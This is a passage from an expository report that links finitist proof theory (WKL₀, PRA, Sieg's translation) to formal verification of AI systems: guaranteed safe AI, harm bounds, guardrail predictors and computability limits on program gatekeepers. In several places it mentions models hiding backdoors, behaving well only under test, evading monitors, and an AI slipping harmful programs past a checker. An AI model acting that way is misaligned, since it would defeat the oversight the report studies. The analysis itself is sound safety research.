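1. This time divide [0, 1] into thirds. Write 0 for the left third and 1 for the right third, discard the open middle third, and repeat. Every real number from 0 to 1 either falls into a discarded middle third or corresponds to an endless sequence of 0s and 1s.
2. Collect all the discarded middle thirds. For each string that is not in T, add its piece, widened a little at both ends but not enough to touch another piece of the same length.
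3. Because T has no infinite path, every endless sequence leaves T at some point. The collected intervals therefore cover [0, 1].
4. By the Heine–Borel theorem, finitely many of them cover it. Let k be the length of the longest string whose widened piece is among these.
5. Take any string t of length k or more and continue it with 0s forever. The resulting point is in no middle third, so it is in one of the widened pieces. The string for that piece is a beginning of t and is not in T, so t is not in T either. T therefore has no strings of length k or more, and it is finite.

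RCA₀ can carry out both arguments, so the theorem and the lemma have the same strength over this base. *From foundations to applications* (2026) shows what happens without the lemma by describing a computable sequence of intervals that covers every computable real number in [0, 1], although together the intervals cover less than the full length. If only computable real numbers existed, this sequence would refute the Heine–Borel theorem.

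### Infinite trees without new promises

Friedman proved that WKL₀ is conservative over PRA for statements of the form "for every x there is a y such that…", where a calculation can check whether a given y works for a given x. This holds even though WKL₀ implies that there are sets no program can compute, which makes it look well beyond anything finitary.

Leo Harrington proved the stronger result that WKL₀ and RCA₀ prove the same statements of the kind that begin "for every set X" and otherwise quantify only over numbers. Suppose RCA₀ does not prove such a statement. Then some countable structure satisfies the axioms of RCA₀ and contains a counterexample X. Harrington showed how to add paths through all the infinite trees without adding any numbers. X is still a counterexample because the numbers have not changed, so WKL₀ does not prove the statement either. Two other theorems complete the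 route to PRA. Friedman showed that RCA₀ proves the same statements about numbers as IΣ₁, which is PA with induction only for "there is" statements, and Charles Parsons showed that IΣ₁ proves the same promises as PRA.

Harrington's argument relies on infinite structures and does not produce the proof in PRA, so a finitist could not use it. In 1985 Wilfried Sieg gave a primitive recursive procedure that turns any WKL₀ proof of a promise into a PRA proof of the same promise.

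A promise that PRA proves also avoids the difficulty described in the previous section, because PRA can prove a deadline as well, namely that the program answers request x within f(x) steps for some primitive recursive function f. To rely on the deadline, we need to assume only that PRA is consistent. The deadline may be useless in practice, since a primitive recursive function can grow as fast as the sequence that began 13, 65533.

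A small addition to WKL₀ can make it no longer conservative over PRA. *Computational reverse mathematics and foundational analysis* (2018) points out that WKL₀ proves Con(PRA) if it is given induction for all statements in its language.

### Simpson's partial realization

In *Partial Realizations of Hilbert's Program* (1988), Simpson argued that these theorems achieve a good part of what Hilbert wanted. WKL₀ proves many of the standard theorems of analysis and algebra, as well as Gödel's theorem that first-order logic is complete. A finitist can accept any finitary consequence of these results. Simpson estimated that at least 85 per cent of existing mathematics can be formalized in WKL₀ or other theories that are conservative over PRA in the same way. This is a rough judgement that depends on what counts as a piece of mathematics.

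Logicians have since extended this result beyond WKL₀. Ramsey's theorem for pairs states that if we colour every pair of natural numbers red or blue, there is an infinite set whose pairs all have the same colour. WKL₀ cannot prove this theorem. But *The proof-theoretic strength of Ramsey's theorem for pairs and two colors* (2016), by Ludovic Patey and Keita Yokoyama, shows that adding it to WKL₀ does not make any new promises provable, and that PRA can prove this.

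Some very ordinary mathematics needs a stronger base, including the theorem that every bounded sequence whose terms never decrease has a limit. Suppose all computer programs are numbered from 1, and let the nth term of a sequence be the sum of 2^−p over every program p ≤ n that halts within n steps. The terms never decrease and never exceed 1, so by the theorem the sequence has a limit. Anyone who knew the limit could find out whether program p ever halts, by waiting until n is at least p and the sum is less than 2^−p below the limit. If p has not halted within n steps, it never will, because halting later would add 2^−p to the sum and push it past the limit. No program can settle this for every p, so the limit is not computable. The general theorem needs ACA₀, which proves the same statements about numbers as PA and is therefore not conservative over PRA. Simpson replies that he claimed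 only a partial realization of Hilbert's program, which seems fair.

The philosopher John Burgess raised a subtler difficulty in 2010. Tait's theses describe finitary reasoning from outside, using notions such as "arbitrary function" that a finitist does not accept. A finitist can follow Sieg's procedure to turn one string of symbols into another, and can then check that the resulting PRA proof is finitary. But the finitist cannot accept in advance that every such proof will be acceptable, because that would amount to a reflection principle for PRA, the assumption that whatever PRA proves is true. This principle implies Con(PRA), which PRA cannot prove, so the finitist has to check the translated proofs one at a time.

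### The price of removing ideal methods

A translated proof can be too long for anyone to check. In *Ramsey's theorem for pairs, collection, and proof size*, Kołodziejczyk, Wong and Yokoyama (2020) observe that in the prominent cases of conservation, removing the stronger axioms usually either lengthens proofs at most polynomially or can make their length grow like a tower of exponentials, 2^(2^(2^…)). The tower's height increases with the length of the original proof, and a tower of five 2s is already 2^65536.

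Jeremy Avigad showed in 1996 that a WKL₀ proof of a Π¹₁ statement can be translated into an RCA₀ proof with at most a polynomial increase in length. Kołodziejczyk and colleagues proved that this still holds for a large class of statements when Ramsey's theorem for pairs is added to WKL₀. Le Houérou and Patey (2026), in *Largeness notions and polytime translation for ∀Σ⁰₃-consequences of RT²₂*, obtained a similar result for a wider class, over a slightly stronger base theory.

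The last step, from IΣ₁ to PRA, can make proofs vastly longer. Patrick Caldon and Aleks Ignjatović proved this, as Zach reports in *Caldon and Ignjatović on Mathematical Instrumentalism*. Removing infinite trees lengthens a proof only a little, but after removing induction for "there is" statements, Burgess's finitist may have to check a proof too long for anyone to write down. For practical purposes it seems better to stop at IΣ₁, since PRA can prove that IΣ₁ is consistent if PRA is.

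One recent conservation result has no known finitary proof. *Lévy–Montague reflection is Π¹₁-conservative over WKL₀* (Pakhomov, 2026) adds to WKL₀ a principle that certain countable families of sets agree with the whole universe of sets about any given formula, and shows that the enlarged theory proves no new promises. The argument builds an uncountably long chain of structures, and Pakhomov could justify the result only by adding to PRA the assumption that full second-order arithmetic proves no false statement of the form "some number has this checkable property". It remains open whether finitary reasoning is enough, and how much longer proofs become without the principle. Somebody who trusts only PRA therefore has no general reason yet to accept a promise proved with it.

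### Untrusted search and trusted checking

Verification divides the work in a similar way. An AI system that searches for proofs corresponds to the ideal methods, since it may rely on guesses or on steps that no person can follow. A proof checker corresponds to the finitary base, because it only applies fixed rules to a finite string of symbols. Real checkers have not always worked correctly, but if one does, its users don't need to trust the AI.

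Without such a checker, somebody has to read the proof. Pakhomov worked on the conservation theorem with Anthropic's model Fable 5, which contributed the idea of building structures in long chains but could not handle the technical details of the main lemma on its own. AI models wrote most of the paper and Pakhomov carefully inspected all of it, so readers rely on his judgement and their own.

The comparison is inexact because Sieg's theorem covers every WKL₀ proof of a promise in advance, whereas a checker approves one proof at a time and gives no assurance about the AI's next answer. An engineer with a checker therefore resembles Burgess's finitist, who also has to inspect each proof, and faces the same problem with length. An AI might be right that a program is safe even though the shortest proof in the checker's theory is too long to produce. Stronger axioms may shorten the proof, but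 they enlarge the trusted base. Many checkers already use axioms far stronger than PRA, and although checking a proof is a finitary calculation, believing the theorem requires trusting those axioms.

Calibration carries over better. The sorting routine at the start of the report compares elements with ≤. Suppose we run it on other kinds of data and require every element of the output to be ≤ every later one. The routine meets this requirement if, for any a and b, at least one of a ≤ b and b ≤ a holds, and if a ≤ b and b ≤ c together imply a ≤ c. Both conditions are also necessary. Given the list a, b, the routine returns b, a unless a ≤ b, so if neither comparison holds, the output is out of order. Given a, b, c with a ≤ b and b ≤ c, it returns the list unchanged, which is correct only if a ≤ c. The routine is therefore unsafe for ordinary floating-point numbers, which include a special "not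 a number" value for which every such comparison is false.

Many of the assumptions behind a safety proof are empirical, for example that a sensor is accurate to two centimetres or that the staff will not disable an alarm. *The Gödel Hierarchy and Reverse Mathematics* (Simpson, 2008) ranks the main theories of mathematics by strength in a single table, but empirical assumptions can seldom be ranked this way. Assuming that the sensor is accurate to one centimetre is logically stronger than assuming that it is accurate to two, but neither assumption implies anything about the staff. When neither of two assumptions implies the other, we have to compare them by evidence, which can change when the sensor gets dirty or the staff leave.

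Sieg's procedure also has no empirical counterpart. It can remove infinite trees from the proof of a statement about numbers because the statement never depended on them. Whether a car stops in time depends on its brakes, so any proof that it will stop must assume that they work, however the proof is rewritten.

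## The case for guarantees relative to a world model

Advocates of "guaranteed safe AI" accept that a proof about a car has to assume working brakes. They propose to put such assumptions into an explicit model of the world, prove that the system is safe relative to that model, and let outsiders inspect both the model and the proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general approach. Its co-authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark.

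### World model, specification and verifier

The world model takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what could happen next. The specification gives each combination of a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and a world model a score from 0 to 1. The verifier calculates or bounds that score, and the system qualifies if the result falls within a permitted range. Under the proposal, public deliberation would ideally set that range. The verifier can check each output before anyone acts on it, so the AI can remain a black box.

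One of the paper's examples is an AI that screens DNA sequences before a laboratory makes them. The specification rules out sequences that someone could use to produce a pathogen or toxin, and the world model relates molecular structure to disease. The verifier must show that the risk from a given sequence is below a set limit.

The world model returns a set of distributions because some things, especially people, are too hard to predict. Engineers can list everything an operator might do and require the specification to hold in every case. The model can then be vague as long as it leaves nothing out. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of the proposal, calls this a sound overapproximation. For instance, to show that a virus cannot infect people, one could compare each of its proteins with every protein on the surface of human cells and check that none would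 let the virus in. Because it has to cover every possible way in, this test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each of the three components on its own scale, according to how much safety it would provide if it worked. Level 3 on one scale does not correspond to level 3 on another.

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
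| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges assess safety | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models made by people | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standardised tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Randomised tests built from templates |
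| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | Logic, with neural networks linking some human concepts to physical states | Automated search for failures, using inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world | AI-written parts, all audited by people | Automated search that also uses internal states |
| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
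| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked after a finite time |
| 9 | | | A proved upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The sorting theorem from the start of the report needs no world model because it relates outputs only to inputs. A specification about harm almost always needs one, since the same output may be harmless in one place and deadly in another. Different parts of a system's world model can also have different levels of rigor, such as a rigorous model of the sensors and a looser one of the people nearby.

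For complex environments, the proposal relies on AI to help build the world model, for instance by writing programs that experts then audit. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) goes further and proposes agents that learn both a predictive model and a formally analysable version of it, with a measurable error between the two.

### Why testing falls short

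Developers now rely mainly on tests and on red-teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that these methods cannot justify high confidence that a system is safe. Users got round ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, even though OpenAI had evaluated it for months. An attacker can hide a backdoor in a model that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing the trigger. A capable system might also recognise a test and behave well only then.

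Tests are also weak evidence of how a system will behave when conditions change. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate on similar roads is probably below one in a million miles. But other drivers may get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them, and then that estimate no longer applies. Even if conditions stay the same, a car with a failure rate of one per million miles has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without a failure. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence takes about three million miles without a failure, and ruling out a rate of one per billion miles takes about three billion.

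The paper also cites bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence for theory but weaker evidence for formal proof, since bridge engineers also relied on inspections and generous safety margins. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves want testing to remain part of a portfolio of methods, with stronger methods for more dangerous systems.

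### Three kinds of guarantee

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* distinguishes three results that people call guarantees:

- A yes-or-no proof establishes a statement outright, such as that two subsystems never run at the same time.
- A proved bound limits a probability. For example, there is at most a 1% chance that a component will exceed 15°C while it operates.
- A proof of convergence shows that a calculation would arrive at a correct bound if it ran for long enough.

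A proof of convergence is by far the weakest of these guarantees. Suppose a system fails on one input in a million, and a program estimates the failure rate by trying random inputs. The estimate provably converges to the true rate. But after 10,000 inputs, there is a 99% chance that the program has found no failures and estimates the rate as zero. Like the promises discussed earlier, a convergence proof has no deadline unless it also bounds the error after a finite time, as a level 8 verifier does. Dalrymple and colleagues include convergence proofs in their definition of guaranteed safe AI but say that strong guarantees require level 8 or above.

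A bound of 1% can be better than a yes-or-no proof if it comes from a much better world model, because each guarantee is only relative to its world model.

### Proofs enforced by hardware

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) made the bolder claim that proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. They start from the fact that no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. As in the previous section, an untrusted AI may write both a program and its proof if it does not write the checker. The checker can be very short; one for Metamath, a formal proof language, takes 300 lines of Python.

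The plan uses proof-carrying code, an idea the computer scientist George Necula developed in the 1990s, in which a program comes with a proof that it meets a specification. "Provably compliant hardware" would run only programs that come with such a proof. Other devices would follow "provable contracts", formal conditions that secure hardware checks before the device acts. "Meta-contracts" would control how people write or change the contracts, for example by requiring a vote.

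Suppose terrorists want an AI to design a virus, a laboratory to make it and drones to spread it. The proposal would require a safety proof before the AI released a design, the DNA synthesiser made the virus or the drones took off, so the terrorists would have to defeat the checks at every stage.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect the deployed programs to be ordinary code, because they consider neural networks too messy to verify. A network would first learn the task, and other AI tools would then extract what it had learned and rewrite it as code. They argue that this need not reduce performance, because networks are powerful because of how well they learn and have no special advantage in running what they have learned. That may be true of some skills, but a program with the abilities of a large language model might be too complex to verify.

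Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledged in 2023 that AI could not yet write and verify software on the scale they needed, but they expected that it soon would. AI has since become much better at finding proofs, which makes this part of their plan look more realistic. The hardware part was further off. Its open problems include sensors with provable accuracy, a formal theory of tamper detection, and limits on the error that comes from treating a physical device as a computation.

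Tegmark and Omohundro argue that safety requires proof, using Gödel's completeness theorem (not his incompleteness theorems). In first-order logic, any statement that is true in every structure satisfying the axioms has a proof from those axioms. So if a safety property has no proof, it fails in some structure that satisfies the axioms. Since computers have finitely many states, they conclude that there must be a way to violate the property, and that a powerful AGI may well find it.

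If a finite machine is completely described, either it can reach a forbidden state or there is a proof that it can't. Gödel's theorem isn't needed to show this, because one can list every state the machine can reach. If the list contains no forbidden state, it is itself a proof of safety, though perhaps an impossibly long one. But a description of a machine in the world always omits something. If safety depends on the night guard locking the door and the axioms omit this, no proof of safety exists, even if the real guard never forgets. The absence of a proof therefore means that either the system has a flaw or its description has a gap. Both are worth knowing about, but a gap is not necessarily a way to break in.

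A system could be provably safe even if no one has found the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that people should still trust only what they can check, because an adversary can fake evidence and manipulate beliefs. This is a strong argument for checkable proofs, though an adversary could also fake the evidence for a proof's assumptions.

### Bounding harm when the true theory is unknown

A proof relative to one world model is little use if nobody knows which model is right. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider a set of theories that all fit the evidence, where one is right but nobody knows which. Following the majority of theories could mean rejecting the right one, but using the highest risk that any of them predicts never underestimates the true risk. To keep this caution from blocking all action, one can ignore theories that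 have become too implausible.

The mathematical version starts with a list of theories and gives each one a prior weight. After each observation, the system multiplies each theory's weight by the probability that theory gave the observation, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. The bound then follows in three steps.

1. Suppose one theory on the list is true and has prior weight w. The reciprocal of its weight starts at 1/w and never rises on average. It therefore has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/(δw). The paper compares it to a share price: if large rises were any likelier, one could profit on average by buying and waiting. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight of the true theory never falls below δw.
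2. Choose a number α smaller than δw. Shortlist every theory whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all theories ranked above it. This combined weight is never more than 1, so the true theory stays on the shortlist.
3. The true probability of harm is therefore at most the highest probability that any shortlisted theory predicts. With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds at all times and for every action.

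Suppose there are four theories with equal prior weights of 0.25. With δ = 0.1, we can set α = 0.02. After some observations, the system considers an action:

| Theory | Weight now | Predicted chance of harm | Shortlisted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.1% | Yes |
| B | 0.25 | 0.2% | Yes |
| C | 0.04 | 30% | Yes |
| D | 0.01 | 90% | No |

The weighted average is about 2.2%, but the cautious bound is 30%. A guardrail that blocks any action with a risk above 5% would block this one only if it used the bound rather than the average.

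All this requires the true theory to be on the list. If it isn't, w is zero and no α will work. A longer list makes an omission less likely but reduces each theory's share of the prior weight. With a million equally weighted theories and δ = 1%, α has to be below 10⁻⁸. The shortlist can then include wildly implausible theories, and almost any action will look dangerous under at least one of them.

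Bengio and colleagues saw this trade-off in a simulation where an agent chose among ten actions and too high a reward set off an explosion. The guardrail blocked nearly everything when α was very small and allowed frequent explosions when it was large. At values in between, it did about as well as the simple average. Even a guardrail that knew the true theory let many agents die if it allowed actions with up to a 10% risk, because 25 actions in a row at that limit give a 93% chance of an explosion. The risk allowed for each action therefore has to be much lower than the total risk people will accept.

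The shortlist helps with a problem that more data cannot solve. A theory that predicts harm and one that predicts only recorded harm fit the evidence equally well until someone tampers with the records. With a small enough α, both will probably stay on the shortlist until then. If tampering is harmful under the true theory, the system can avoid the first instance of it.

### How likely is a dangerous predictor?

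No computer can calculate the exact weights for a realistic list of theories. A trained network would have to approximate them, and an AI proposing actions might learn to exploit the network's errors. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed using a "Scientist AI", which predicts without pursuing goals of its own, as a guardrail for other systems. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) bounded the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor.

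One proposed design trains a predictor on records such as "this person claimed X", so that it treats X as a claim to explain rather than a fact. Training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. A guardrail withholds any answer that, by the predictor's own estimate, would raise the odds of a chosen harm too much. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it, even with this guardrail, would raise the odds of the harm by more than a set amount compared with never answering.

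The theorem groups predictors into bands with similar training error. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. Then the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. The bound holds because C × R limits the dangerous share in every band, and therefore also the average over all bands.

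The difficult part is showing that C × R is small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Their example is a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail would have to misjudge 100 exchanges with each of 100 users. If each error had an independent probability of 1%, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that this is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. One shared misconception, for example about which remarks harm vulnerable people, could cause all 10,000 errors. They say that neither C nor R can be calculated directly in practice. They also say that finding many dangerous predictors could refute a claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

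The 2026 theorem can drop the requirement that the true theory be on a list only because it measures danger by the harm an ideal reasoner would expect, given the same data and prior weights. A hazard that such a reasoner would miss therefore does not count. The theorem also assumes that this reasoner would itself be safe to use with the guardrail.

### Adding up the assumptions

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal verification as providing "a 100% guarantee given specified assumptions", but adds that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems behave. To tell what such a guarantee implies about actual risk, we also need to know how likely the assumptions are to fail.

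*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) considers a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

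The same reasoning gives a general form for conditional guarantees. Suppose a proof shows that the probability of harm is at most ε if assumptions A₁, …, Aₙ all hold.

1. Harm can occur either when all the assumptions hold or when at least one fails.
2. The probability that they all hold and harm occurs is at most ε.
3. The probability that at least one fails and harm occurs is at most the probability that at least one fails.
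4. That is at most the sum of the separate probabilities of failure, because adding them counts any overlap more than once.

Therefore

P(harm) ≤ ε + P(A₁ fails) + … + P(Aₙ fails).

The assumptions do not have to be independent. As an example with invented probabilities, suppose an AI controls a water treatment plant, and a proof shows that the risk of a poisonous release is at most ε = 10⁻⁶ if four assumptions hold.

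| Assumption | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| The world model covers everything relevant that the plant can do | 0.5% |
| The specification covers every kind of poisonous release | 0.2% |
| The sensors are as accurate as stated | 0.2% |
| The proof checker and the hardware work correctly | 0.1% |

The failure probabilities add up to 10⁻², so the bound is 1.0001%. Tightening the proof to ε = 10⁻⁹ lowers the bound only to 1.0000001%, while halving all four failure probabilities lowers it to 0.5001%. Once ε is small, further effort should go into the assumptions, starting in this case with the world model.

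The actual risk may be much lower than the bound, because a failed assumption does not always lead to harm. Multiplying each term by the probability that the failure causes harm gives a tighter bound. Monitoring can lower this probability. Dalrymple and colleagues want deployed systems to check for signs that the world model is wrong and switch to a simple backup controller if they appear. If this prevents harm in nine failures out of ten, the bound for the plant falls to about 0.1%. But an intelligent adversary would look for the failures that the monitor misses.

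Some assumptions must also keep holding over time. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the world model has at most a probability q of being wrong at each step, a guarantee covering n steps holds with probability at least (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, that bound is 37%. They therefore suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again.

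Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into bad theory, a bad model and faulty calculation. Formal proof protects very well against faulty calculation, which is common. As examples, they cite the binary search error that Bloch described and studies suggesting that hospital staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong. But a proof does not show that the theory or the model is adequate.

Safety engineers use the same addition in safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. According to *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the doubt about a conclusion is no greater than the sum of the doubts about the claims supporting it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied this to part of an argument that an AI could not help cyberattackers. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed 99.3% confidence in each of seven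 components, which they thought would be very hard to achieve. A total doubt of one in a million would allow each component a doubt of only about one in seven million.

### What advocates say is still gained

The defence of guaranteed safe AI argues mainly that every approach to AI safety depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that guaranteed safe AI requires people to write those beliefs down. Experts can then test the sensor model without understanding the AI, and critics can look for harms missing from the specification. The defence explicitly does not promise "100% safety". It says the approach suits power grids and supply chains better than chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal specification of safety.

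Dalrymple and colleagues compare this approach to the regulation of other dangerous industries, where a developer must state the assumptions behind a safety claim and a regulator can reject them. They also think it would help rivals cooperate, since each could check the other's proof without trusting its author. People could reuse a good specification or world model for later systems, so each improvement to one would benefit more than one guarantee.

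These benefits seem real even when the numbers are rough. In the water plant example, an engineer who doubts the 0.5% for the world model can replace it with 5% and see at once that the bound rises to about 5.5%. If the plant were only judged "safe" informally, the engineer would find it hard to tell how much that judgement depends on the model.

The sum includes only the assumptions someone has listed. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every effect relevant to the specification, but that coverage is itself an assumption, and probably the hardest one to quantify. A complete calculation would include a term for unlisted assumptions, and for an unfamiliar and very capable AI that term could be larger than all the others combined.

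## The case that general AI systems cannot be verified

The bound at the end of the previous section starts from a proof that harm is unlikely if certain assumptions hold. Some researchers argue that, for general enough AI systems, nobody can count on finding such a proof, even if every assumption is true. They build on results from the 1930s to the 1950s about computer programs. Recent papers extend these results to AI agents, finite computers and the people who rely on AI. Most of the mathematics is correct, but it usually implies much less about any particular AI system than the papers' titles suggest.

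### From the halting problem to Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually halts. Suppose such a program D existed. We could then write a program G that takes the code of any program p and uses D to find out whether p halts when given its own code. G runs forever if D outputs "halts", and halts if D outputs "runs forever". When G is given its own code, it does the opposite of what D outputs, so D is wrong about this case and cannot exist.

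A safety checker that was right about every program would solve the same problem. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, based their argument on programs like this one:

```
run(M, w)       # run program M on input w, in isolation
open_safe()     # the forbidden action
```

A program that runs another program, M, on input w and then opens a safe will open it if and only if M halts on w. For example, if M searches for the solution to a puzzle until it finds one, the program is safe exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A checker that could determine, for every program, whether it ever opens the safe could also determine whether any M halts on any w, which is impossible. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world, and conclude that strict containment is impossible.

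Opening a safe is only one example. Henry Gordon Rice proved the general result in 1953:

> Let P be a property of the function that a program computes. If some programs have P and others do not, then no program can decide, for every program, whether it has P.

The proof uses the same trick. Take a program that runs forever on every input, and suppose it lacks P. (If it has P, exchange the roles of P and its opposite.) Choose some program q that has P, and write a program that first runs M on w and then behaves like q. This program has P if M halts on w. Otherwise it runs forever on every input and lacks P, so anyone who could decide P could decide halting. The theorem applies to what programs do, not to how they are written. For example, it is easy to decide whether a program has fewer than 100 lines.

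### What a certificate can confirm

Rice's theorem leaves open whether one could at least confirm every safe program, given enough time, or every unsafe one. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, answers this for an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides from the code whether each may run. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitting programs and another for forbidding them. Every verdict needs a certificate, which a checking procedure can always verify in finite time, although the search for one may go on forever. The answer depends on the rule:

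| Rule | Can certificates cover every violation? | Can they cover every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition: never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Confidentiality: publish the same report whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Responsiveness: eventually answer every request | No | No |

A violation of the prohibition is easy to certify by giving the number of steps after which the safe opens. But if every program that never opens the safe had a certificate, then every M that never halts would have one too, through the program above. We could then run M while searching for a certificate. Either M would halt or the search would find a certificate, which would solve the halting problem. So no system of certificates can cover all the programs that never halt.

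For the other two rules, proving that a program follows the rule, or that it breaks it, can also require showing that some M never halts. For secrecy, suppose the secret is 0 or 1. One program runs M and publishes the secret if M halts, so it keeps the secret exactly when M never halts. Another publishes 0 immediately if the secret is 0, and waits for M to halt before publishing 0 if the secret is 1. The rule ignores how long a report takes, so this program leaks the secret exactly when M never halts. For responsiveness, one program answers request number n only if M has not halted within n steps, so it answers every request exactly when M never halts. Another waits for M to halt before answering anything, so it fails exactly when M never halts.

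Pérez-Acle traces all these results to one condition. Certificates can cover a whole category of programs only if a finite record of a program's visible behaviour is enough to place it in the category, and nothing the program does later can remove it. "Sends a signed report before it acts" meets this condition, while "never does X" and "always eventually does X" do not. People who write rules for AI agents could therefore require visible actions where possible.

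Some of the programs without a certificate look ordinary. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. It was unproven in November 2026, with no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸. A short program can check the even numbers in turn and open the safe if it finds one that is not such a sum. The program is safe exactly when the conjecture is true. In Pérez-Acle's tests, it passed every trial run of up to a million steps, while a similar program for the false conjecture that every square is below one million failed at step 1,001. A proof of Goldbach's conjecture would also certify the first program, so establishing its safety is a hard mathematical problem rather than one that can never be solved.

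For any rulebook, you can also write a safe program that it fails to certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook and opens the safe if it finds one. A certificate would therefore make the program unsafe, so a rulebook that never certifies unsafe programs cannot certify this one. The search never ends, and the safe stays shut. The program is only slightly longer than the code that checks the rulebook's certificates. Pérez-Acle built one for each of four simple certifiers, and each program consisted of the certifier's own code plus about 940 characters.

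This argument has the same structure as Gödel's, but it is about a safe instead of arithmetic. If we believe that the rulebook is sound, we can see that the program is safe, just as we can see that Gödel's sentence G is true. We can add the claim that the program is safe to the rulebook, but there will be a new program of the same kind that the enlarged rulebook cannot prove safe.

### Time limits and random programs

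Real programs run for a limited time on machines with limited memory, so in principle a gatekeeper can settle any question about them. The gatekeeper can find out whether a program opens the safe within T steps by running it for T steps in a sandbox, where opening the safe has no effect.

No checker that is always right can be much faster, on every program, than simulating the program up to the time limit. A program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker finishes well before the time limit, its prediction is wrong. Pérez-Acle tried this on eight checkers with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The one that simulated the whole run was right every time. The other seven were wrong at every limit about the programs written against them. These seven included one that simulated half the run and one that looked for the forbidden command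 in the code.

A machine with m bits of memory has 2^m possible states, and in the worst case a checker needs roughly that many steps, which soon becomes infeasible as m grows. For 300 bits, less than 40 bytes, 2^m is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. This limit applies only to checkers that must be right about every program. A checker that can return "don't know" may be fast.

To see how often ordinary programs open the safe, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions for a simple machine. Only 1.6% ever opened it, and most of those did so early. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2%, a 16-step test missed 2.9% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length.

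Longer tests did not help in the same way with confidentiality. Tests of every length wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on program length. Each of the 5,434 programs that the longest test wrongly rejected published the same endless report for both secrets but at different speeds, so one copy was always ahead when the test stopped.

Pérez-Acle concludes that the difficulty comes from adversarial programs, not typical ones. This is reassuring about honest mistakes in short programs, but less so about a capable AI trying to get a harmful program past the gatekeeper, because it would not choose its programs at random.

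### What a gatekeeper can still guarantee

A gatekeeper does not have to classify every program. Let P be the set of permitted programs, and let O be the smaller set of programs it has an obligation to admit. It needs only a list A that it can check, such that

O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

The list must contain everything in O and nothing forbidden, but it may leave out safe programs that nobody needs. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can meet both demands exactly when some decidable set A lies between O and P. If the gatekeeper may never reach a verdict on some programs, it is enough that certificates cover A. When O equals P, A must also equal P, and the impossibility results apply.

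Engineers already use such lists. The Linux kernel, for instance, lets users load small extension programs, called eBPF programs, only if its verifier can prove them safe, and the verifier rejects some safe ones. *Constructive realization of self-referential prediction limits in quantum control* (2026) notes, in a discussion of Rice's theorem, that type systems in programming languages similarly restrict how people may write programs so that particular properties become decidable.

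A crude list can exclude many safe machines. In one family of very small machines, a rule that admitted only machines that do not contain the forbidden operation admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. A better list would admit more, but whether it would admit enough depends on what people need the AI to do.

### The regress of verifiers

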